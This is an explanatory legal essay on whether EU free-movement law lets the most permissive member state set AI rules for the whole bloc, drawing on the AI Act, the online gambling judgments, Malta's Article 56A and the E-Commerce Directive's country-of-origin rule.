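# Whether free movement rules let the most permissive country set AI rules for a whole bloc

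## How one country's rules can reach another country's market

A single market is a group of countries that have agreed to let goods, services, people and capital move between them with few legal obstacles. The European Union (EU), which has 27 member states, runs the most developed one. Its members still write many of their own laws, so two sets of laws could apply when a company in one member state sells to customers in another. The country where the company is established, or where an authority first approved its product, is the home state. Any other country where it has users or customers is a host state. A single market needs a way to decide which state makes the rules for the sale and which enforces them.

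An artificial intelligence (AI) company can send software across borders for almost nothing and serve all 27 EU countries from an office in one. If complying with its home country's law were always enough, a developer could set up in the country with the weakest AI rules, or the least active inspectors, and sell to the rest of the bloc from there. The most permissive country would then decide which AI products reach people in the strictest one. EU law allows something close to this in some fields and rules it out in others.

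Two hypothetical products show the difference. Companies established in state A make both and sell them in state B, whose government wants stricter rules. The first is a companion chatbot, a consumer app that talks to its subscribers as a friend or partner would. State B wants to ban design features that make users emotionally dependent on it, and state A has no such rule. The second is a tool that employers in B use to rank job applicants from their CVs. State B wants an outside audit for discrimination before any employer uses it, while state A accepts the developer's own assurance that it does not discriminate.

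### The EU's institutions and its two main kinds of law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes new EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, then amend and adopt them. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law, including the founding treaties, and national courts must follow its rulings. Much of the law on free movement comes from its judgments rather than from legislation.

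EU laws on products and services usually take one of two forms. A regulation applies in full, and in the same terms, in every member state. A directive sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own laws to reach it, according to the European Union's *Types of legislation*. A directive therefore produces 27 national versions, some of which may be less strict than others.

### Four answers to the question of whose rules apply

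The oldest answer is to apply the host state's rules, which Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, call the "when in Rome" principle. The host state regulates the products sold to its consumers, and its main obligation is to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones. It has generally accepted foreign rules on how companies make those products, such as labour law. Under this principle, State B could hold companies in A to the same audit requirement and design limits as its own companies.

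The drawback is cost, since a company that has satisfied one government has to satisfy at least one other, and possibly 26. Fichtner (2006), in *The Rise and Fall of the Country of Origin Principle*, reports that the Commission's 2002 survey of trade in services found that differences between national laws were a greater burden than open discrimination, and that the expense could keep small firms out of foreign markets.

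Under mutual recognition, the host state must admit what a company lawfully sells in the home state unless it can justify a restriction. The Court of Justice set out this principle for goods in 1979 in *Cassis de Dijon*, a case about a French liqueur. Fichtner describes the principle as a rebuttable presumption that home-state rules protect the public about as well as the host's own. France rebutted that presumption in a 1986 case about woodworking machines. German safety rules were written for operators with more training than French workers usually had, so the Court let France apply its own requirements to machines from Germany.

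Lawyers disagree about how strong the presumption is. The Commission has long read it broadly, as a duty to admit, in principle, any product lawfully on sale elsewhere in the EU. The legal scholar J. H. H. Weiler thought the Court advocated mutual recognition but in practice only checked whether the two countries' rules did the same job. Fichtner sides with the narrower reading, which also fits the woodworking case better. On that reading, a lenient state's rules affect other countries less than one might expect. If state A has no rule about emotional dependence, state B has nothing to recognise as equivalent, and the gap in A's law is B's best argument for a restriction. B would still have to show that the restriction suits its aim and goes no further than necessary.

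Under the third answer, home-state rules, B can't make that argument. The home state's law governs the service, without any comparison of the two countries' laws, and the host state may depart from it only on the grounds and by the procedures that the legislation lists. EU lawyers call this the country-of-origin principle. In 2004 the Commission proposed a directive that would have extended the principle to services in general. A host state could have acted against an individual foreign provider only in exceptional circumstances, for reasons such as the safety of the service. Except in urgent cases, it would first have had to ask the home state to deal with the problem, then notify both that state and the Commission. The Commission dropped the principle from the draft in 2006 after Parliament demanded major changes, but other laws already included it, among them the one on online services.

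Fichtner notes that legislators tended to choose home-state control where only the service crosses the border, as with broadcasts and downloads, and host-state rules where a company sends workers abroad. AI software usually crosses borders without any staff. Under a pure country-of-origin rule, if A had no rules on companion chatbots, its companies could offer them in B without following B's rules on them. B could still regulate its own chatbot companies, but they would then compete at home against rivals without the same duties. That disadvantage would give B a reason to relax its law, which is why people fear a "race to the bottom".

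The fourth answer is to replace national rules with common ones, a process known as harmonisation. Some common rules set only a minimum, so each member state can ask more of its own companies but normally has to admit foreign ones that meet the minimum. Under maximum harmonisation, national law may neither undercut nor exceed the common rule on the matters it covers. Both kinds prevent state A from setting weaker rules than those agreed, but maximum harmonisation also prevents state B from requiring more of anyone, so a weak compromise in Brussels binds strict countries as well as lenient ones. Fichtner adds that agreement is hard to reach among so many governments and that a single rule may suit some countries badly.

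### Writing a rule and enforcing it

Countries that agree on common rules still have to decide who will enforce them. Nicolaidis and Shaffer insist on separating rule-making from enforcement. Governments can write their rules separately, jointly or in some mixture. But without a global enforcement agency, they argue, the host state can only check foreign products itself or trust the home state's checks. EU members have a third option, which is to hand enforcement to a central body such as the Commission.

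Rules and enforcement can therefore come from different places. Two governments may keep different standards but agree that a laboratory in the exporting country will test products against the importing country's requirements. Or all the governments may share one strict standard but leave each company to be supervised by its home country's authority. A lenient authority can then weaken the standard in practice.

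A home authority has some reason to be lenient. Fichtner, drawing on the legal scholar Stephen Weatherill, explains that the home state pays for an inspection and may harm a company that employs its own voters, while the customers the inspection protects live and vote elsewhere. The Commission or another government can take a neglectful state to court, but such cases are slow, and it is hard to prove that an authority has done too little. When the Commission defended the services draft, however, it argued that home authorities are best placed to supervise a provider effectively and continuously. Both views can be right, because an authority can have the best access to a company and little incentive to use it.

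Banking shows what a host state risks. *Home Country Control with Consent* (Schammo, 2013) explains that a 1989 directive introduced a single licence that let a bank operate across the member states under the main control of the state that licensed it. Iceland is outside the EU but takes part in its single market, and its supervisors were responsible for Icelandic banks' branches in Britain. When the banks failed in the financial crisis, British depositors faced losses, and the UK government used powers from an anti-terrorism statute to secure the banks' assets. The episode is stronger evidence that Britain was exposed than that Icelandic supervisors were lax, since banks can also fail under careful supervisors. Member states nonetheless grew wary and resisted Commission proposals to give the lead supervisors of banking and insurance groups more power over subsidiaries in other countries.

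Central enforcement avoids the home state's conflict of interest, but it usually requires a regulation. In November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would turn an existing consumer-protection directive into a regulation. The official reason is to replace 27 national versions with one act. The more important reason, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), is that the Commission wants to investigate certain infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can do so only for provisions that apply directly, without national laws to implement them. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

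### A test in three parts

For any given rule, three questions settle whether a lenient home state sets the standard elsewhere:

1. Does meeting the home state's requirements open the host market?
2. Does the law bar the host state from adding or enforcing its own rule?
3. Do the home state's rules or enforcement in fact differ from the host state's?

A lenient state sets the bloc's standard only if all three answers are yes. If meeting A's requirements does not count in B, the chatbot has to qualify again there. If it does count but B can still enforce its own rule, the chatbot can enter B's market, and B can then restrict it or order it off sale. If A and B have the same rule and enforce it equally strictly, it makes no difference to users which of them is in charge. The last question covers enforcement as well as the wording of the law, because A may have adopted the same text as B but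 have an authority that seldom opens a case.

Applied to the companion chatbot and B's wish to limit emotional dependence, the test comes out differently under each of the four answers.

| Whose rules apply | Does meeting A's requirements open B's market? | Does the law bar B's own rule? | Can A be more lenient than B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state's rules | No | No | Yes, but only for its own market |
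| Mutual recognition | Yes, unless B justifies a restriction | Only if B cannot justify it | Yes, though a wide gap helps B's case |
| Home state's rules | Yes | Yes, apart from listed exceptions | Yes |
| Common rules (maximum harmonisation) | Yes | Yes, if B's rule is stricter; B's power to enforce the common rule varies | Only in enforcement |

The result can also differ from rule to rule for the same product. For instance, State B may have to admit the ranking tool but still be free to apply its general labour law to employers who use it.

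### The AI Act and the two products

The most important common rules for both products are in the AI Act, an EU regulation that entered into force in August 2024. Under *Recital 1* of the preamble, the Act aims to give the internal market a uniform legal framework for AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, recounts the fear behind this, that governments would pass their own AI laws and split the market. The Act's requirements rise with the risk, and the European Commission distinguishes four levels. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, from December 2026, AI that generates non-consensual intimate images. High-risk systems, such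 as those for credit scoring or for examining visa applications, need risk assessment, sound data, activity logs, documentation and human oversight. The third level requires disclosure, for example for chatbots and deepfakes. Most AI in use falls into the lowest level, for which the Act has no new rules. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run, have separate obligations.

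The ranking tool is high-risk because the Act's list includes software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives a nearly identical example, in which the developer of a CV-screening tool is the "provider" under the Act and a bank that screens applicants with it is a "deployer". The high-risk requirements for such tools will apply from 2 December 2027. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and certifying these systems were late.

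The companion chatbot fits the Act less neatly. Its provider must make users aware that they are talking to a machine, and may not manipulate them harmfully or exploit their vulnerabilities. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that EU law has otherwise mostly reached AI companions indirectly. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, under which providers of companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* lists both protecting minors and upholding the digital single market among its aims. The duty would not apply to a companion that reliably kept minors out. State B would have to legislate alone to protect adults from the same design features, if EU law allows it.

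## Treaty freedoms and the online gambling cases

Where the EU has no common rule, each member state may write its own. State B could then ban companion chatbots that make adults dependent on them, but the ban would have to comply with the free-movement articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which are Article 34 for goods and Article 56 for services. Online gambling is the hardest test of these articles, because Malta licenses companies that sell mostly to people in other countries, some of which have much stricter laws.

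### What a state has to prove

Article 34 forbids quotas on imports from other member states and all "measures having equivalent effect". In *Dassonville* (1974), the Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase to cover any trading rule that could hinder trade between member states, even indirectly or potentially. Article 56 forbids restrictions on services that a company in one member state provides to a customer in another. In *Säger* (1991), a dispute over a British firm that handled patent renewals for clients in Germany, the Court extended this ban to rules that treat domestic and foreign firms alike, if they make the foreign service harder to offer. Almost any strict national rule therefore counts as a restriction, and the main question in most cases is whether the state can justify it.

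To do so, the state has to show four things:

1. The restriction serves a legitimate aim. The Treaty names a few, including public policy, public security and health, and the Court has added others, such as consumer protection. Shielding local companies from competition doesn't qualify, and neither does raising revenue.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it can actually help to achieve the aim.
3. The state pursues the aim consistently. It may not ban a foreign service because of a danger that it encourages at home.
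4. It is necessary, meaning that no milder measure would protect people equally well.

Lawyers often treat consistency as part of suitability. Generally, only aims named in the Treaty can justify a rule that openly discriminates against foreign companies.

Each state chooses how much protection it wants, and courts judge necessity against that level. In *Alpine Investments* (1995), about a Dutch ban on cold-calling investors, the Court added that a rule is not disproportionate merely because another member state has a milder one. National courts usually apply the test. A judge who is unsure what EU law requires can pause the case and ask the CJEU, which interprets the law and sends the case back for a decision on the facts.

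*Cassis de Dijon* (1979) shows how a state can fail to justify a trade restriction. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, and the French blackcurrant liqueur in the case had between 15% and 20%. Germany argued that weak spirits accustom people to alcohol more easily than strong ones. The Court rejected this because German shops already sold many weak drinks and people often diluted strong ones. Germany also argued that a weak liqueur had an unfair price advantage, because alcohol was the expensive, heavily taxed ingredient. The Court thought a label stating the strength would be enough to address that. Germany therefore had to admit the liqueur, although nobody doubted that health and fair trading were legitimate aims.

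The host state must also take account of checks that a product has already passed. In a 1981 case about a French disinfectant, the Court let the Netherlands require its own approval, but Dutch officials could not needlessly repeat laboratory tests if the French results were available to them. Likewise, if the tool that ranks job applicants had already passed an independent discrimination audit in state A, state B would have to consider whether that audit met its own requirement. A developer's own assurance would not carry the same weight.

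### Mutual recognition in legislation

The Court's principle was hard to use in practice because a small exporter might need years of litigation to overturn a refusal. For goods, the EU responded with Regulation 2019/515, which has applied since April 2020 to products, or aspects of products, not covered by common EU rules. A seller can sign a declaration that its product is lawfully on sale in another member state, and the host authority must accept the declaration and supporting evidence as proof. The seller can normally keep selling while the authority investigates. To restrict the product, the authority must give a written decision identifying the national rule, the public interest behind it and the evidence that the restriction is proportionate.

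The regulation requires the host state to justify blocking a product, but it does not change the legal standard. The state can still block a product that fails its justified safety rules. The regulation also covers only goods, so it would not help a company that sells a chatbot by subscription. A talking doll with a companion chatbot inside would count as a good, but EU toy safety law would govern much of its design.

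The EU adopted a separate directive on services in 2006. The first draft, by Commissioner Frits Bolkestein, contained the country-of-origin principle, which the Commission later dropped. Trade unions had opposed it because they feared that firms from low-wage countries would bring their own countries' employment rules with them, and the "Polish plumber" became a symbol of that fear during France's 2005 referendum on an EU constitution. The draft left posted workers' minimum pay to the host state, but it would have removed some of the paperwork that host states used to check on foreign employers, so the unions' worry about enforcement was better founded than their worry about wages.

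Article 16 of the Services Directive, adopted in place of the country-of-origin principle, allows a host state to impose a requirement on a foreign provider only if it does not discriminate, is proportionate, and is necessary for public policy, public security, public health or the environment. Consumer protection is not among the four grounds. Article 16 is therefore stricter on host states than Article 56, under which they can rely on consumer protection and other public interests.

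The Services Directive excludes gambling because, according to its preamble, the special nature of gambling leads states to pursue policies of public order and consumer protection. The Commission's 2004 draft would have exempted gambling from the country-of-origin principle only temporarily and raised the possibility of common rules, but none followed. The E-Commerce Directive, the main EU law on online services, also excludes gambling. A Maltese operator that wants to sell in Germany without a German licence can therefore rely only on Article 56.

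### Gambling judgments from 1994 to 2014

The Court showed little sympathy to the first gambling operators who relied on free movement rules. In *Schindler* (1994), British customs officers seized invitations to enter a German lottery, which two of its agents had posted to people in Britain, where large lotteries were then banned. The Court held that a lottery is a service and that the ban restricted the free movement of services. But it accepted the ban with hardly any scrutiny of proportionality, citing moral and religious objections, the risk of fraud, and the harm that gambling can do to individuals and society.

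In *Gambelli* (2003), the Court examined the state's own conduct more closely. Italy had prosecuted people who ran agencies there that collected bets and sent them over the internet to a bookmaker licensed in Liverpool, while the state was expanding its own betting market to raise money. The Court held that a government that encourages people to gamble for the benefit of the treasury cannot defend a restriction by citing the need to reduce gambling. It required restrictions to limit betting "in a consistent and systematic manner".

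By the time *Placanica* (2007) reached the Court, Italy's highest court had identified a different aim: drawing gamblers away from criminals and towards operators that the state could supervise. A state with that aim can consistently license more betting shops and even advertise them, because legal operators then take customers from illegal ones. But Italy had excluded companies with publicly traded shares from its tender for licences, and the Court found that this went further than fighting crime required. Italy could not punish people for working without a licence when it had unlawfully refused to consider granting one. The result rested on the unlawfulness of Italy's procedure and not on the bookmaker's British licence.

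*Liga Portuguesa* (2009) concerned whether Portugal had to accept a gambling licence from Gibraltar. Bwin, a betting company registered in Gibraltar, sponsored Portugal's professional football league and took bets online, although Portugal had reserved such betting for a charity in Lisbon. The Portuguese authorities fined Bwin and the league. Bwin argued that Gibraltar already supervised it. The Court ruled that, without common rules, a licence and controls elsewhere were not sufficient assurance for Portugal's consumers, because even the home authorities could find it difficult to assess an internet operator's integrity. In *Stoss* (2010), it stated explicitly that member states have no duty to recognise one another's gambling licences under EU law as it stands.

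Operators nonetheless had some success in *Stoss* and its companion case, *Carmen Media*. Germany's states had reserved lotteries and sports betting for public monopolies, officially to fight addiction. Yet the monopolies advertised heavily, and the authorities had allowed private casinos and slot machines to expand, even though these are more addictive. The Court held that German judges could legitimately conclude from this that the monopolies were unsuitable for their stated purpose. In *Carmen Media* it added that a general ban on online gambling could be suitable even if the same games remained legal offline.

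When a host state's ban fails for inconsistency, the host can repair its law by tightening its control of the other games, opening a licensing scheme or changing how it advertises. The Court does not replace the ban with the lenient state's rules. But in *Winner Wetten*, decided on the same day as *Stoss*, it ruled that a state cannot keep applying the defective rule while it prepares a replacement. This benefits the lenient state, because until the new law is ready, the foreign operator may have to comply with little besides the law of its home state.

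However, the Court did not let one German state's lenient rules invalidate the other states' bans. For about a year, Schleswig-Holstein issued online casino licences while the other fifteen states kept their prohibition. An operator from Gibraltar argued that this made the German system inconsistent. In *Digibet* (2014), the Court found that a temporary experiment in one state did not seriously weaken the policy of the others.

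### The judgment of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 the CJEU decided Case C-440/23, which concerned two companies in Malta, European Lotto and Betting and Deutsche Lotto- und Sportwetten. They offered online slot machines and bets on lottery draws under licences from the Malta Gaming Authority but had no German licence. ECIJA's *Case CJEU C-440/23 on cross* (2026) dates the disputed play from 5 June 2019 to 12 July 2021. The player, who lived in Germany, sued there for the lost stakes, then assigned the claim to a third party, which sued the companies in Malta. The Maltese court had to decide whether Germany's gambling law was compatible with the Treaty, and it asked the CJEU for help.

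German law generally banned online games of chance, except for sports betting, horse-race betting and some lotteries. On 1 July 2021, Germany replaced the ban with a system of prior approval. The companies argued that the ban was unlawful, not their service, because Germany had prevented them from obtaining permission for slot machines and lottery bets.

The Court rejected this. Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026), a state may ban online casino games and bets on lottery results to steer gambling into supervised channels and combat illegal markets. It may do so even if a provider is lawfully established and supervised in another member state with similar aims. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU rules that online gambling licences carry no cross-border protection* (2026) highlights the reason, which is that two states with the same aims may still want different levels of protection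 and use different means to achieve them. This comes close to rejecting mutual recognition for gambling, since the operator cannot win even by proving that Malta has the same aims as Germany.

The companies' argument that German law was inconsistent also failed. Germany allowed slot machines in physical premises, but the Court found that online play carried greater risks because a player can reach it at any time, alone and anonymously, with no limit on how often. Germany also allowed online sports betting. According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), the Court distinguished this from online casino games because sports betting appeals to a smaller group and depends on how often matches take place, while casino games can attract everyone, especially the young. This fits with *Stoss*. In 2010 Germany had been restricting the less addictive games and letting the more addictive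 ones grow, whereas the later law, at least online, placed the tighter restrictions on the more addictive games.

The companies could also point out that Germany had abandoned the ban. In the Court's view, the change to a licensing system might simply be part of a controlled expansion, and neither that change nor a transitional period in which Germany tolerated some operators undid the legal consequences of the earlier ban.

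The civil consequences matter more to operators than the ban itself. The EU's Rome I Regulation applies the law of the country where the consumer lives to a consumer contract if the company directed its business there. German law therefore governed these contracts, even though the companies' terms referred to Maltese law. If the German ban was lawful, EU law did not prevent a court from treating the contracts as void and ordering the companies to repay the stakes. The player did not abuse EU law by gambling and then asking for the money back. The CJEU accepted that the player might have known of the ban, but left any question of bad faith to national law.

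The Court told the Maltese court what EU law permits but did not decide any refunds. The rest of the dispute depended on German contract law and on what a Maltese court could order under Maltese legislation.

### Malta's Article 56A

A court judgment in Vienna or Berlin is of limited use to a player if the operator keeps its money in Malta. The Brussels I bis Regulation is supposed to solve this problem. Each member state must recognise judgments from the others without a special procedure, and its courts may refuse only on a short list of grounds, one of which is that recognition would be "manifestly contrary to public policy".

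In June 2023 the Maltese parliament turned that exception into a general rule. Article 56A of the Gaming Act, which critics still call Bill 55, bars lawsuits against a licensed operator or its staff if the action undermines the legality of a gambling service that Maltese law allows. It also orders Maltese courts to refuse to recognise or enforce foreign judgments in such actions.

*Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2026) traces the provision to how Malta built its online gambling industry. The government wanted Malta to be a European centre for online gambling, so it created comparatively liberal rules and a licence that covered services supplied from Malta as well as within it. Many companies registered there to sell mainly abroad. Some advertised in Austria and Germany and ran German-language websites without meeting those countries' requirements. The Maltese government argued that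 the foreign restrictions were unjustified, so the companies could reasonably presume that Article 56 entitled them to do this. When courts in Austria and Germany mostly disagreed and began ordering refunds, Malta passed the new law.

Spielerschutz Sigma, an Austrian company that finances players' lawsuits, commissioned a legal opinion to find out whether its business could continue. The opinion concluded on 5 July 2023 that Article 56A was so clearly contrary to EU law that no Maltese court could conceivably apply it, but a Maltese court did so on 1 August. The company sued its lawyers in Vienna for the fee and its later losses, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the Maltese provision was compatible with the Brussels regulation.

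On 23 April 2026 Nicholas Emiliou, one of the Court's Advocates General, issued a non-binding opinion advising the judges not to answer. He reasoned that the dispute was about whether the lawyers had been careful, and careful lawyers can still be wrong. In case the judges disagreed, he also examined the Maltese law and found it "manifestly incompatible" with the regulation.

Emiliou's main reason was that a court asked to enforce a foreign judgment may not reopen its substance. An operator that thinks an Austrian judge has misapplied Article 56 must appeal in Austria. The public-policy exception is for extreme cases, and Malta could not assume in advance that every judgment against its licensees was one. Emiliou added that Malta's law depended on a reading of Article 56 that the Court had consistently rejected. The CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24* (2026) states the correct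 reading, which is that a Maltese licence is valid in Malta and in any other member state that chooses to recognise it. He also thought the law was meant to protect an industry that Malta calls essential, but the Court's case law does not accept economic damage as a reason to refuse to enforce a judgment.

Malta's defence is that the law merely describes an exception that already existed. The Malta Gaming Authority's *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A* denied that there was a "blanket ban" on enforcing European judgments against its licensees. That is correct only in that the provision does not cover every kind of claim. An unpaid supplier, for example, could presumably still enforce a judgment for the debt. But for the claims the provision does cover, the court "shall refuse" enforcement and has no room to consider the individual case. Malta also argued that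 players were abusing free movement and that the foreign gambling laws were unjustified. The April judgment greatly weakened that argument for the German ban, though another country's law could still be found unjustified.

The European Commission began its own infringement procedure against Malta before any of this reached a judgment, with a letter of formal notice on 18 June 2025 (EAPIL, *Commission Opens Infringement Procedure Against Malta for Non-Compliance*, 2025). It accused Malta of breaking the ban on reviewing other countries' judgments and of discouraging foreigners from suing operators in Maltese courts. If Malta's reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can issue a reasoned opinion and then take the case to the CJEU.

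On 19 November 2026 the Court followed the Advocate General's first recommendation and declared the Austrian questions inadmissible, without ruling on the Maltese law. *Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that a lawyer in Austria had expected this, given rumours that the parties had made up the dispute to get it to Luxembourg. Article 56A therefore remains in force more than three years after Malta adopted it. *CJEU declines to rule on Malta's Bill 55 shield law* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that the infringement case was still pending on 22 November.

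### Host states win in court, operators stay in the market

Under the three-part test from the first section, a lenient gambling licence should have no influence abroad. Meeting Malta's requirements does not give an operator access to the German market, and Germany may enforce its own rule. Only the third condition holds, since Malta's rules are more lenient.

In practice, people in Germany and Austria could play on Malta-licensed sites for years. The losses in Case C-440/23 cover about two years. SBC News' *European Court of Justice shuts down Malta's freedom of movement arguments* describes another customer's claim against the betting company Tipico for losses between 2013 and 2020, before Tipico obtained a German licence. The same article puts gambling at around a tenth of Malta's GDP, although that figure includes business that was lawful everywhere. Emiliou refers to thousands of refund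 claims in Austria, Germany and elsewhere. That many claims show there were more than a few isolated breaches, but none of these numbers measures how much unlicensed gambling took place, because many players never sue.

Part of the explanation is that the law was uncertain for a long time. *Gambelli*, *Placanica* and *Stoss* gave operators a credible argument that a particular host country's rules were invalid, and each country's courts had to settle the point separately. Germany also took more than a decade to agree on a new licensing regime. Operators could earn money throughout and face refund claims only later. A successful refund lawsuit compensates the player afterwards but doesn't prevent the gambling.

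Article 56A then made the refunds hard to collect. Because creditors could not reach the operators' Maltese assets, Emiliou considered it "virtually impossible" for them to obtain payment. The home state was now protecting its companies from the host state's courts, which went further than having lenient rules or slow inspectors.

Host states and players have looked for ways around Article 56A. In *Wunner*, decided in January 2026, an Austrian player had sued the directors of a Maltese casino company personally for his losses. Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies applicable law for online gambling torts* reports that the law of the player's country of residence applies to such claims, since the damage occurs there. Another Austrian player asked for a European account preservation order, which freezes money in a bank account before the creditor tries to collect it. Courts grant these orders only in urgent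 cases, and they may count Article 56A as a relevant factor, according to Mondaq's *Maltese legislation prohibiting the enforcement of foreign judgments is a relevant factor*. Both routes might reach assets that Maltese courts do not protect, since directors may own property and companies may hold bank accounts outside Malta.

Austria is preparing a stronger measure. It plans to replace its present system with one open to several licensed online operators, and applicants would have to pay their overdue taxes and any final judgments in favour of players. Illum's *Il-Qorti Ewropea ma tiddeċidix* (2026), an article in a Maltese newspaper, reports that the finance committee of the Austrian parliament approved the changes on 24 November 2026. To be eligible, companies without a local licence would have to stop serving Austria by 31 December, and the first new licences would take effect on 1 October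 2027. The details may still change before the final vote. If the condition survives, an operator that wants an Austrian licence will have to pay the judgments that Malta refuses to enforce. The condition would not affect a company that is willing to leave Austria or to keep operating there illegally.

iGaming Capital reports that some operators have already left certain markets or restructured to limit their exposure to claims. The host states' legal victories have therefore had an effect, but it came late and varied from one company to another.

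### Applying the test to a ban on the companion chatbot

Suppose no EU legislation applied to companion chatbots, and state B banned apps designed to make adults emotionally dependent on them. A company in state A, which has no such ban, sells its app to subscribers in B. The ban would restrict the company's freedom under Article 56 even if it also applied to B's own developers, because the company would have to redesign its app or stop selling it in B. B would therefore have to justify the ban.

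A companion chatbot shares several of the features that persuaded the Court in Case C-440/23. It is available at any hour, and people usually talk to it alone, with nobody to notice how much time they spend. There is no natural limit to how often they return. It also appeals to young and vulnerable people. If B said it aimed to protect consumers and their mental health, a court would very probably accept that aim as legitimate.

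B could not count on the same latitude, however. The Court lets states choose their own gambling policy partly because moral and cultural attitudes to gambling differ so much between them, and partly because of fraud and crime. Member states were regulating lotteries and casinos long before the internet, but companion chatbots are too new for any comparable tradition. The main danger of chatbots also comes from the product itself, even when the company is honest, so the argument from *Liga Portuguesa* that an online company's honesty is difficult to check would help B less.

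A precedent outside gambling helps B. In *Omega* (2004), the city of Bonn had banned a laser game in which players pretended to shoot each other, although the British company that supplied the equipment operated such games lawfully at home. Germany argued that simulated killing offended human dignity. The Court upheld the ban and held that its validity did not depend on other member states sharing Germany's view. It also noted that Bonn had prohibited only the version in which players aimed at people. By analogy, B would have a better case for banning particular features, such as messages that plead with a user not to end a conversation, than for banning companion apps as a whole.

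B would also need evidence. Research on gambling addiction goes back decades, but the causes of dependence on chatbots are harder to establish, because people who turn to companions may already be lonely. In a 2003 case about Denmark's restrictions on vitamin-enriched food, the Court accepted that a state may act before the science is settled, but required a detailed assessment showing a real risk, based on the latest research. Denmark lost because it had applied a general policy without making such an assessment for each product. B should therefore be able to say which design features it thinks cause harm, and why.

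Fundamental rights set a further limit. In April 2026 the full CJEU ruled against Hungary for prohibiting or restricting minors' access to media content about homosexuality and gender reassignment. The Court accepted that protecting children is a legitimate aim, but it found direct discrimination that no aim could justify and held that the subject of the content did not by itself show that it was harmful. B's rule would be safer if it regulated how the chatbot binds users to it, and not the subjects they may discuss. A rule that banned only same-sex virtual partners, for instance, would fail.

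If B lets video games and social media use the same techniques to keep people online, the company will argue that making it alone stop is inconsistent. B could answer that an app that poses as a friend or lover creates a different kind of attachment, much as Germany could distinguish slot machines from sports betting. That answer would be harder to defend if B subsidised a domestic companion app with the same features, which would put B close to Italy's position in *Gambelli*.

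Necessity would probably be the most disputed issue. The company would propose warnings, time limits or a cooling-off period instead of a ban, and *Cassis de Dijon* would support it, because the Court preferred a label in that case. But a label works for people who can read it and then choose freely, and the concern is that dependence weakens that choice. B could reasonably reply that a warning offers little protection to someone who is already attached, if its evidence supports this. It could also point out that A has no safeguards for B to recognise as equivalent.

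So Article 56 would probably allow a well-designed ban, although B would find it harder to justify than a ban on online slot machines. If the Services Directive also applied, B could no longer rely on consumer protection as such, and would have to present dependence as a matter of public health or public policy.

Another difference is that most countries already require a licence for gambling, so a foreign operator without one breaks the law from its first day. A companion chatbot needs no licence in most places, so the company in A could sell it lawfully in B until B adopted a ban. During that period, the most permissive country would set the standard because no other country had legislated.

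After that, B would face the same difficulty as Germany and Austria in making a foreign company comply, and it might get less help from private lawsuits. Gambling losses can be large enough to attract companies that finance claims for a share of the proceeds. A chatbot subscriber would usually recover much less, even with a full refund, so few funders would take the case to court.

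## The country-of-origin rule for online services

State B's ban on dependence-forming chatbots would have a fair chance of being upheld under Article 56 alone. But a companion chatbot is an online service, and the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 applies the country-of-origin principle to such services. Under this directive, B's law must be justified and proportionate, but B must also act against a particular service, and it must normally ask state A to deal with the problem first.

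### What Article 3 covers

Article 3 gives each member state two duties. As a home state, it must ensure that online service providers established on its territory comply with its law. As a host state, it may not restrict online services from other member states "for reasons falling within the coordinated field". The CJEU reads these duties together to mean that, within that field, only the home state regulates the service.

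The article applies to "information society services". EU law defines these as services normally provided for remuneration, at a distance, by electronic means and at the individual request of the recipient. Advertisers can pay instead of users, so a free search engine qualifies. Broadcast television doesn't, because viewers receive a programme when the broadcaster sends it, not when they request it.

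The coordinated field is the range of national requirements that Article 3 reserves to the home state. It includes requirements for starting an online business, such as authorisations and qualifications, and for running one, such as rules on the provider's conduct, the content of the service, advertising, contracts and liability. It excludes requirements for goods as such, for their delivery and for services not provided electronically. B could therefore set safety standards for a talking doll that a website in A sells to B's residents.

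The boundary is open to dispute, as a French case shows. In 2020 France capped the price of hand sanitiser and ordered a Belgian online pharmacy to respect the cap, although Belgium had none. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treated the cap as a requirement for goods, reasoning that the gel had to be affordable during the shortage to help prevent infection. In *La directive sur le commerce électronique vidée de sa substance*, Wery (2026) calls this reading unprecedented and criticises the court for not referring the question to the CJEU. The objection is strong, because a price is a term of sale, and if a court can treat it as a property of the product, it can do the same with many other rules on online selling.

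The directive does not cover some subjects at all. García Vidal (2026), in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*, lists tax, data protection, cartels, notaries, representation in court and gambling. An annex exempts other fields from Article 3 only. According to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(1999)427* (2000), these include copyright, industrial property, parts of insurance law and contractual obligations in consumer contracts. The consumer contract exemption helps B a little, because B can apply its own law on unfair terms or subscription cancellation to the chatbot company. An age check would be hard to fit under this exemption, because the check determines who may use the service.

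### How a host state can depart from the rule

Article 3(4) allows a host state to restrict an online service from another member state if it meets five conditions:

1. The measure is necessary for public policy, public health, public security or consumer protection. Public policy includes protecting minors and prosecuting crimes.
2. It targets "a given information society service" that harms one of those interests or poses a serious and grave risk to it.
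3. It is proportionate.
4. The host state has asked the home state to act, and the home state has done nothing or too little.
5. The host state has notified the home state and the Commission of what it intends to do.

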